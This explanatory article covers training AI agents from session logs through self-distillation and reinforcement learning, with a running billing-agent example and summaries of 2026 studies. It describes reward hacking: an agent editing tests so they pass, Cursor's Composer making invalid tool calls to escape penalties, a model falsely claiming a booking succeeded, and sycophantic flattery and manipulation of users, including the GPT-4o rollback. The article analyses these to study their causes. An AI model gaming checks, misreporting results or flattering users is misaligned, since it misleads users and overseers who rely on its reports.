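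Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model first finds the part of its trajectory that went wrong. The teacher keeps everything before it and rewrites only that part, and the student trains on the rewritten text. In the billing session, the student's work would end with reading the test failure, and the teacher would then open the function and write the repair.

They trained Qwen3-8B this way on online shopping (WebShop) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld):

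| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Best competing method for each task | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Rewriting the faulty part | 52.4% | 33.1% |

The method did worse when it rewrote a randomly chosen part, so finding the mistake mattered. It also did worse when the teacher rewrote everything after the mistake. But the same model has to find the mistake, which it did with help from environment observations and task outcomes. A model that took the passing test as proof of success would have no reason to rewrite the step where the agent edited that test.

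### Experience Distillation

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, published in July 2026, reaches the ideal described in the first section by an approximation called Experience Distillation. In the ideal version, the teacher would redo each task with its past experience in view, but that would require running the task again. Instead, the method returns to each decision point in the recorded session and has the teacher choose a new action there. It doesn't carry out that action. It moves on to the next recorded point, and the student learns to make the teacher's choices without the experience in its prompt:

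loss = − Σ log p(teacher's action at step t | recorded history up to step t)

In the billing session, the teacher would see a summary of the whole session, including the complaint. Just after the agent read the test failure, the teacher would probably choose to open the function. After the agent changed the test, the teacher might choose to restore the original test. The student could therefore learn both to avoid the mistake and to recover from it, although nobody would have checked that either action worked.

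The researchers tested the method on 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games. The agent tried each task several times, with its earlier attempts and their feedback in context. The table shows the success rate on software tasks and the average score on the games.

| Method | Software tasks | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no experience in context | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Original model, experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
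| Fine-tuning on the logged sessions | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

On the software tasks, having the experience in context raised the success rate by 71.1 points. Experience Distillation achieved 64.8% of that improvement, or 46.1 points, without the experience in context. Fine-tuning on the same sessions achieved only 3.8%. On the games, Experience Distillation achieved 93.4% of the improvement, while fine-tuning left the model slightly worse than before, at −2.6%. This comparison is fairer than the one with old chat logs, since the agent had written the sessions itself. Fine-tuning teaches the student to copy the actions the agent took before it had learned from the sessions, while in Experience Distillation the teacher replaces them with the actions it would take afterwards.

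The researchers also compared Experience Distillation with on-policy distillation on two of the games. Experience Distillation kept 96.7% and 98.4% of the improvement from having the experience in context, whereas on-policy distillation kept 9.1% and 0.4%. They suggest this is because the student rarely took the good actions on its own, which agrees with the later finding by Hao and colleagues. Hübotter and colleagues had found the opposite on the programming problems, where SDPO reached 48.8% and fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers reached only 42.7%. This may be because Qwen3-8B could already solve 27.9% of those problems, so its own attempts gave the teacher more good work to reinforce.

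The researchers got the 64.8% figure by testing the model on the same tasks they had trained it on. For the software tasks, they also kept a successful attempt in the experience, so the model could learn the solution to a particular task as well as a general skill. On 494 new software tasks, the success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, a gain of 4.2 points compared with 46.1 on the tasks the model had practised. A billing agent trained this way would probably be much better at repairing the same date function than at repairing another company's tax calculation.

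## When the hindsight teacher misleads

Training on hindsight helps only if the extra context leads the model to better choices. The advantage formula measures only how much the context changes a token's probability, and a bad hint can change it as much as a good one.

Suppose we show the billing agent's teacher the harmful lesson from the memory store instead of the user's reply. The lesson is "If a date test fails, update the expected value." The probabilities in this example are again invented.

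| Choice | Agent | Teacher with the user's reply | Advantage | Teacher with the harmful lesson | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the test file | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| Open the function | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

With the harmful lesson, the same calculation moves the agent further towards the test.

*ECOS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a teacher's advice agreed with results on the household and shopping tasks described earlier. Advice agreed if it favoured commands from attempts that did better than average, or discouraged commands from attempts that did worse. At the end of training, only 47% of the advice, weighted by strength, agreed with the results on household tasks and 53% on shopping tasks, which is about what random advice would score. The measure is rough because correctly discouraging one bad command in a successful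 attempt counts as disagreement.

A large change in probability doesn't prove that a turn mattered, either. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more training weight to the turns whose probability changes most with hindsight, but notes that this doesn't measure how much each turn affected the final reward. The weighting was still useful alongside a reward. With the full method, a small model's success rate on shopping tasks was 75.2%, compared with 56.4% with GRPO, and the method did better than a version that weighted all turns equally.

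A teacher can give bad advice for at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

### A wrong hint or lesson

The harmful lesson about date tests is one example. A user who wrongly insists that February 2100 has 29 days would provide another. The better the teacher follows instructions, the more reliably it would pass on this error.

Small flaws in the context may not matter much, but a lesson with a wrong conclusion is more dangerous. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher the right answers to maths problems together with reasoning that might contain errors. The student scored 76.9% on one competition test, compared with 77.3% when the reasoning was correct. However, the answers were always right, and the method also used a reward to limit bad updates.

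*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A teacher that makes random errors may do harm as the only training target but help as a small addition to an outcome reward, while a teacher that is consistently wrong can do harm in both cases. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar difference between labels reversed at random and labels reversed by a rule. Errors from a stored lesson are likely to be systematic, because the teacher applies the lesson in every session that retrieves it.

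*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra context on three agent benchmarks. It found that choosing the context that changed the model's behaviour most, as measured by the KL divergence between student and teacher, could favour misleading context. It worked better to choose context that made the two disagree strongly at the specific steps where the student had gone wrong. To do this with session logs, a developer would first have to find those steps.

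### A teacher too weak to use a right hint

Suppose the user writes, "Your function is wrong for February 2100." The function's leap-year condition only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, then ends with a colon. The colon comes too early because the condition also needs an exception for most years divisible by 100. In SDPO, the teacher has to infer this without writing out any reasoning before it scores the student's tokens.

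If the student gave the colon a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.88, the advantage is only −0.02, and the student learns almost nothing from a correct complaint. A teacher that had identified the missing exception might give the colon 0.10, making the advantage −2.20.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) draws on earlier evidence that finding a reasoning error can itself take reasoning. Its remedy is to give the teacher a written critique before it scores the student's work. A larger model may also help, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests.

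The student's text can mislead even a capable teacher. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the text begins with a mistake, the teacher may make the same one. For example, once the billing agent has written, "The expected value in this test looks outdated," editing the test is a natural continuation, even when the teacher's context includes the user's complaint.

### Reliance on context the agent will lack

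A teacher can give perfect answers and still make its student worse. Suppose an agent writes billing code for many companies, half of which use payment dates and half invoice dates. When a request doesn't specify which date to use, the agent asks 60% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it uses the right date in 80% of these sessions.

During training, the teacher sees a later message that states the rule, so it always uses the right date and never needs to ask. The student doesn't see that message, so it matches the teacher most closely across all companies by choosing each date half the time and never asking. It now uses the right date in only 50% of sessions.

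A lesson such as "repair the function and leave the test alone" is much safer, because the agent can follow it without knowing anything about the particular session.

*DAPD* (2026) calls this failure a "privilege illusion", in which the student behaves as if it still had the teacher's context. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that saw only a maths question sometimes referred to "the given solution", a phrase that makes sense only for the teacher. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists privileged-information bias as a possible cause of failure in agent training, citing *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026).

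Checking whether the hint improves the teacher's answers, as Sallade and Scharfstein recommend, would not catch this problem. The message about invoice dates would easily pass that check. In the comparison of 16 kinds of context, leaked information could also change the teacher's performance without helping the student.

### Style mistaken for substance

The user's complaint in the billing session is short and blunt, so it may make the teacher's replies shorter and blunter. Suppose the agent begins its next message with "Sure!" with probability 0.60, and the complaint lowers this to 0.05, giving "Sure!" an advantage of −2.48. If the complaint lowers the probability of opening the test file only from 0.80 to 0.50, the advantage of opening the file is −0.47. Training would then push about five times as hard against the greeting as against the mistake.

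A few tokens can dominate this kind of training. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, about 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total difference between student and teacher. Whether this helps or harms the student depends on whether those tokens mark real decisions or habits of speech.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) tested how much the content of the hint matters by showing the teacher a different problem and its solution instead of the solution to the student's problem. Students still improved on the original models across three maths benchmarks and remained competitive with students whose teachers had seen the right solution. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from how a model behaves after reading any worked example. A developer could run a similar check by showing the teacher a complaint from an unrelated session and discounting any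 changes that this complaint also produces.

Two correct solutions can also produce conflicting training signals for the student. Suppose one repair of the date function uses a calendar library and another implements the leap-year rule directly. The student starts to import the library with probability 0.30. The teacher raises this probability to 0.80 after seeing the first repair but lowers it to 0.10 after seeing the second. The student would get an advantage of +0.98 in the first case and −1.10 in the second for the same reasonable choice.

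*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) found that swapping one valid solution for another could substantially change the teacher's predictions. Its method shows the teacher several partial versions of a solution and averages its probabilities, which improved results in maths and science. Averaging also reduces the conflict in the invented example, where the mean of 0.80 and 0.10 is 0.45, giving a modest advantage of +0.41.

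### How correct solutions can weaken reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how a teacher's confidence affects mathematical reasoning. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

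| Help in the prompt | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

More help made the answers more accurate, shorter and more confident. But a model working alone needs to notice when an approach is failing. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition test, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they trained it instead on 800 correct answers written without help, it scored 51.0%. Wrong labels can't explain the difference, since all the answers in both sets were correct.

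On-policy training with SDPO caused the same kind of loss. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher saw full solutions, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. To test whether losing the doubt words contributed, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during ordinary GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO.

These results seem to contradict SDPO's gains on chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues suggest that task variety explains the difference. The chemistry set contained only six main types of question, and the programming test reused its 131 training problems. A model can learn short, confident routines for such tasks. The maths set had 14,000 problems, and the final tests contained new ones. With 128 or fewer maths problems to train on, SDPO quickly scored well on them, with answers up to eight times shorter.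 But scores on new problems fell more when the training set was smaller.

The same could happen with a billing agent that repeatedly fixes similar functions. It might become faster and more accurate at that work while getting worse at unfamiliar bugs, and an evaluation that used only its usual requests would not show the decline. The maths results may not fully apply to agents, because an agent can check its work by reading files and running tests. But an agent that imitates an overconfident teacher might also skip those checks.

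Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation harmed five models trained to reason at length. Their average accuracy on competition maths fell by up to 17% in relative terms, and the drop was larger when the teacher received more privileged context. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this work in mathematics, attributes the harm to the kind of information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself. It notes that the same information harmed these reasoning models but helped models trained mainly to follow instructions.

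Self-distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found that first attempts became more accurate but extra attempts helped less. A teacher shown one successful attempt favours similar ones, so rare but correct methods can disappear. This would matter to a developer who runs an agent several times and keeps the best result.

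### Why search agents learned too little

In July 2026, researchers tested feedback-augmented self-distillation on agents that answer questions by searching for information. The teacher saw successful attempts and performed better than the student, but training was unstable.

The models relied on stock patterns of reasoning and searching. Their attempts looked varied but depended little on the question. Suppose an agent almost always writes, "I need more information, so I will search for the main topic." A successful attempt in the teacher's context may barely change the probability of that sentence. If student and teacher both give the next word a probability of 0.97, the word's advantage is zero, even if the search turns out to be useless. The researchers call this decoding collapse and warn that existing evaluation measures can miss it.

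The teacher's guidance was also inconsistent. The researchers traced this partly to the model and partly to the prompt, and found that inconsistency from the prompt could make the training signal much worse. The two repairs of the date function show how changing the prompt could reverse the advice.

The researchers got better results with a teacher whose weights followed a moving average of the student's. Performance could drop during warm-up but eventually improved. Kim and colleagues found that a slowly moving teacher did worse than one that never changed, because an overconfident student gradually made its teacher overconfident too. Both findings can hold if a moving average is steadier than copying every update but still transfers some of the student's flaws to the teacher. A fixed teacher avoids that feedback loop, but it can't improve as the student learns.

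### The October 2026 reality check

Zhong and colleagues compared ten self-distillation methods for agents with GRPO under a common protocol. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on four benchmarks: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments in a text environment (ScienceWorld), questions that require searching (Search-QA), and online shopping (WebShop). Testing every method on all 12 combinations of model size and benchmark took 132 training runs and 12,124 GPU-hours.

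Five of the methods use the teacher for a separate training objective, three use its preferences to adjust the reward signal for individual tokens, one uses it to change both rewards and advantages, and one adds continuations written by the teacher after the environment has verified them. None of the trained agents had the privileged context during testing.

Only two methods, PCSD and AgentOPSD, had a higher average final score than GRPO. The table also includes OCSD, which came fourth. The last column gives the average validation score during training.

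| Method | Average final score | Average during training |
|---|---|---|
| PCSD | 54.26 | 38.45 |
| AgentOPSD | 51.34 | 34.41 |
| GRPO | 49.68 | 36.89 |
| OCSD | 49.50 | 39.88 |

PCSD had the highest average but did not come first in any setting. It beat GRPO in six settings, lost in five and tied in one. The best method varied with task and model size. On household tasks, for example, a different method won at each size.

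Severe failures had a large effect on the averages, and a single failed run can change which method appears better. ICSD beat GRPO in seven settings but averaged only 44.75. Its 4-billion-parameter shopping agent finished with a success rate of 0%, compared with 66% for GRPO. If ICSD had matched GRPO there, its average would have been about 50.3, slightly higher than GRPO's.

Zhong and colleagues trained each method only once per setting, so their results can't show whether another training run would have collapsed. They tested each finished agent with eight random seeds, but this measures variation in the agent's answers, not variation between training runs. Their averages also combine success rates from some benchmarks with a task score from ScienceWorld.

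#### Unstable training and extra cost

A good final score sometimes followed a long collapse. On household tasks with the 4-billion-parameter model, AgentOPSD reached 60.0% after 35 training steps. It then scored no more than 4.3% in six consecutive checks from step 45 to step 70, but recovered to 79.3% by step 100.

In the same setting, OCSD reached 85.0% at step 60 but finished at 51.4%. Nine of the 132 runs ended at least 20 points below their best validation score. Saving earlier versions would help if the developer had a reliable test for choosing among them.

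GRPO+OPSD, which combines GRPO with a distillation term, did even worse on those household tasks. It fell from 39.3% at step 20 to zero and ended at 2.1%, although it came first on shopping at all three model sizes. Its failure is weak evidence about the effect of bad advice from the teacher, because in the version Zhong and colleagues tested, the update from the distillation term didn't depend on the teacher's scores.

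The extra computation often brought no benefit. Self-distillation took longer than GRPO in 112 of the 120 comparisons, and in 58 of those it also produced a lower score. On average, PCSD took 1.17 times as long as GRPO, and AgentOPSD took 1.19 times as long. On household tasks, AgentOPSD averaged 68.1% after all 100 steps, compared with 58.1% for GRPO, but in the time GRPO took to finish, AgentOPSD had reached only 37.6%.

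#### What happens without rewards

All ten methods also received rewards from the environment, so these tests don't measure how well the methods learn when the outcome is unknown. A developer may not know whether a real session succeeded, and then no reward would counteract bad advice from the teacher.

Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier paper's scores, which suggest how much the reward contributes. These include scores for a baseline that learns from the teacher's preferences without GRPO's reward-based training.

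| Training | Household tasks, 3B | Shopping, 3B | Household tasks, 7B | Shopping, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Teacher's preferences only | 28.1% | 3.1% | 32.8% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | 75.0% | 63.3% | 81.2% | 72.6% |

The teacher's preferences improved performance somewhat on household tasks and hardly at all on shopping. Other hints or models might do better, but most of the performance in these tests depended on rewards.

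### ECOS: checking the advice against outcomes

Zhang and colleagues introduced ECOS in November 2026. It addresses the central weakness by comparing the teacher's advice with what happened in the environment. The agent attempts each task eight times. The same model then writes a reflection on each attempt and combines the reflections into one lesson, which becomes the teacher's extra context.

ECOS judges individual commands by grouping moments across the eight attempts when the agent saw similar observations and had the same actions available. It estimates how well the attempt went after each command and gives the command a score, A, which is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. A useful command can therefore get credit even if the attempt failed.

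ECOS then multiplies the teacher's advice by

m = 1 + sign(d) × tanh(A / 0.5)

Here d is the teacher's average advantage across the tokens of the command. The tanh function only gives values between −1 and 1, so the multiplier stays between 0 and 2. It gives more weight to advice that agrees with the outcome and less to advice that conflicts with it.

The next table applies this to the billing example. It treats each choice of file as a single token and assumes that, under the original tests, opening the test file scored −0.5 and opening the function scored +0.5.

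| Teacher's context | Choice | Original advice | Multiplier | Adjusted advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's reply | Open the test file | −2.08 | 1.76 | −3.7 |
| User's reply | Open the function | +1.50 | 1.76 | +2.6 |
| Harmful lesson | Open the test file | +0.17 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| Harmful lesson | Open the function | −1.39 | 0.24 | −0.3 |

ECOS weakens the harmful advice without reversing it. The agent also trains with GRPO, so the environment's rewards can correct its behavior. But if the reward came from the edited test, opening the test file would earn a high reward, and ECOS would strengthen the harmful advice.

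The outcomes also train the model to write better lessons. In simplified form, the reward for a lesson is the average of A × d over comparable commands, with A measured relative to the other commands in the same situation. In the billing example, a lesson with the same effect as the user's reply would receive about +0.90 and the harmful lesson about −0.39, so the model would become more likely to write lessons like the first.

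ECOS uses the teacher's advice to train only the agent's commands, and trains the agent's reasoning with GRPO alone. This guards against the privilege illusion, because the teacher's reasoning may refer to a lesson that the agent will not have.

#### Results

On 134 household tasks not seen in training, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.8% of the time with ECOS and 74.8% with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 86.6% and 78.9%. With ECOS, the larger model did much better than with GRPO on tasks with two objects, but worse on simple object placement (76.4% against 87.5%) and cleaning (82.8% against 93.5%).

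Zhang and colleagues also trained the smaller model with parts of the method removed. They tested it on household tasks from the familiar set, so the scores are higher than those above.

| Version | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Full ECOS | 91.5% | 75.0% |
| Without training on annotated lessons first | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Without outcome checks on advice or lessons | 85.0% | 72.7% |
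| With the teacher also guiding the agent's reasoning | 89.9% | 52.3% |

The outcome checks added 6.5 points on household tasks and 2.4 on shopping. The annotated lessons added more on both. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote those lessons, so ECOS learns partly from an outside teacher before its own loop begins. On shopping, limiting the teacher's advice to commands was the most important choice.

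The multiplier made the advice agree with outcomes more often, but far from always. At the end of training, applying it raised the share of advice that agreed from 47% to 57% on household tasks and from 53% to 74% on shopping tasks.

All these results come from the team that developed ECOS, and the October benchmark didn't include ECOS. Zhang and colleagues ran their own GRPO comparison on the unseen household tasks. For the familiar tasks and shopping, they quoted the competing methods' scores from another paper, a practice that Zhong and colleagues criticise. Zhang and colleagues also used only one random seed for training, so the results don't show how often an ECOS run might collapse. Training with ECOS took about 30% longer than with GRPO.

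A developer couldn't apply ECOS directly to ordinary session logs, which usually contain one attempt per request and no reliable reward. The billing company would need to recreate each task, let the agent try it eight times, and run the original tests after every attempt.

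## Signals that reward the wrong behaviour

Even the original tests are useful only if the reward is based on them. If the billing agent earns a reward whenever the tests pass at the end of a session, it can earn one by editing the tests, and training will make such edits more common. This is a reward misjudgement, a consistent difference between what a signal rewards and what the developer wants.

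Random grading errors tend to cancel out over many sessions, but a systematic misjudgement favours the same behaviour every time. Reward hacking begins when the agent finds that behaviour during training and learns to repeat it more often, so the misjudgement can do little harm until someone trains on it.

Suppose the agent edits the test in 60% of its attempts and tries to repair the function in the rest, and 60% of its repairs work. The table compares three rewards, each worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. (All the numbers are invented.)

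| Reward | Average for editing the test | Average for trying a repair | Chance of editing the test after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test passes | 0 | 0.60 | 11% |
| The same, with 20% of verdicts reversed at random | 0.20 | 0.56 | 38% |
| The tests pass at the end of the session | 1.00 | 0.60 | 71% |

The agent still edits the test less often than before with the noisy reward, but more often with the misjudged reward. A larger log would only make the increase more certain.

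The last column assumes an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which training multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(βr) and then rescales. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, which is 3 in the table. For this model, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the probability of a behaviour changes by

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

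where p is the probability before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) with and without the behaviour, and Z is the average over all outcomes. The behaviour spreads only if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p × (1 − p) explains why reward hacking can start quietly. If the agent had edited the test in only 1% of attempts, the misjudged reward would have raised that to 1.6%, which a developer could easily miss.

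### Cursor's real-time training

The clearest public account of these problems in a working product is Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), which describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate the user.

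Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, or saved version of the model. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. The company then evaluates the new checkpoint on several tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

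This speed keeps the data on-policy or close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that even then the signal is noisy and needs large batches. Older data would also increase the risk of strengthening a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer is trained by reinforcement learning on session logs, not self-distillation. It learns from a score, without a hindsight teacher that rereads the session. The account is still relevant to self-distillation because systems such as OpenClaw-RL and ECOS combine a hindsight teacher with rewards.

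Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are stronger evidence that the rewarded reactions became more common than that the code improved. Users may also keep edits they haven't checked.

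### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer twice learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. In the first case, Cursor originally left sessions with invalid tool calls, such as badly formed ones, out of the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because an excluded session could not earn a negative reward.

This happened on hard tasks in particular because honest attempts at them earn a negative reward on average. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If the agent has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Some of their probability shifts to the broken call, which isn't penalised, and this can happen without the model intending it. With an 80% chance of success, an honest attempt earns +0.6 on average, so training doesn't discourage it.

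Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the calculation, a broken call would now earn −1, so even an attempt that will probably fail, at −0.6, is the better choice.

Any rule that removes sessions before grading could cause the same problem. For example, a developer might leave out sessions in which the user never replied, because their outcome is unknown. If users tend to leave after a certain kind of bad answer, this rule would remove those sessions before the answer could be penalised.

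In the other failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, asking has the higher expected reward whenever an edit is less than 50% likely to be good.

This was harder to correct because asking is often right, for example when a user hasn't told the billing agent which date belongs on an invoice. In the simple calculation, the agent would still edit whenever the edit was more likely than not to be right. But a quirk in Cursor's real reward function meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised.

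Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they changed it. One option would be to score a question by the edit that eventually follows it, so that only useful questions earn credit.

### What users can expose

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but that it is also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

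This works only for faults that users can see. Suppose an accepted session earns +1 and an objection earns −1. If repairing the code works 60% of the time, it earns 0.2 on average. Editing the test makes the tests pass every time, and only users who read the file changes will object. If 10% of users notice the edit, it earns 0.8 on average, and it earns more than repairing the code as long as fewer than 40% notice.

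Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model in almost exactly this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The model's task was to help simulated users book tickets, but the booking tool always returned an error. The users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the failure. After training on that feedback, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded or sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

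Feedback may improve as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues say that users now typically react to an edit within an hour, but may in future return only every few hours. They expect this feedback to be clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. But a user who returns to a finished billing module with passing tests may have even less reason to check how the agent produced it.

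### When users approve of what harms them

A user who sees everything may still reward the wrong behaviour, because what satisfies a user may not benefit them. The best-known example is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them even when they are wrong. In the billing session, a sycophantic agent would accept a user's false claim that February 2100 has 29 days and change a correct function to match.

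Williams and colleagues also trained a model on user feedback in simulated therapy conversations. Users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and some gave better feedback if the model encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while behaving normally with everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect. Using a model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users give such feedback.

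#### The GPT-4o rollback

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

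The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Neither signal has changed, but their combination now rewards flattery. (These scores are invented.)

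In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

#### Love reactions

Meta saw a similar trade-off when it trained a model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions to its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, first trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

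A signal that predicts satisfaction very well can stop doing so once a model trains on it. When the researchers trained the model to earn hearts, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one. But the helpfulness score fell more as the weight increased, and the safety score fell at both weights. With too much of this training, the model added endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart when they closed a friendly conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes.

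#### Evidence from 2026

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched real conversations with Claude for cases in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

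Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the model's advice or judgements and the conversation showed signs of regret. They were higher than average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The comparison can't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

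Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not substantially change the risky behaviour. That is better than raw approval would suggest, but it doesn't correct the problem.

Shapira and colleagues measured the conflict more directly. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave a higher average score to agreement on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as their formula predicts.

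They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, it would be a problem for learning from session logs, where the user nearly always does both.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in this behaviour is log(m₁/m₀)/β. In the billing example, this is about 0.16 for each edited test and would keep the rate of editing at 60%. A penalty of 1 would reduce the rate to 11%, the same as if the reward came from the original test. A program can easily detect an edited test, but the penalty would also apply to edits that the user had asked for. Detecting agreement with a false claim is much harder because it requires knowing that the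 claim is false.

### Checks before release

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it reaches users. Cursor's gate stops versions that do clearly worse on its evaluations, but it could easily miss the broken tool calls, because Composer's success rate hardly changes if it makes them only on tasks it would almost certainly fail anyway. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring, not the gate, also revealed the decline in editing.

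Most of OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update looked good before its release. The standard evaluations included no specific test for sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the A/B test was unlikely to catch a fault caused by training on user approval. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results are good.

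A/B tests have another weakness because users change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score by leading users to send it prompts it handles well. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If users bring it fewer hard tasks, so that the share of easy tasks rises from half to three quarters, its success rate rises from 70% to 80% even though the agent hasn't improved. Testing on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. The paper also notes that users may need time to discover what a better model can do, so a short A/B test can miss real progress.

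*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots, which Meta trained to increase user engagement. The reward model gave version 12 a win rate over its predecessor of 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% on prompts from an internal set. In the A/B test, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of trouble. It also tries to keep a new version's win rate from the reward model below 65%, so an unusually high score is a reason to delay a release. These checks are still designed around engagement, which may not be what benefits the user.

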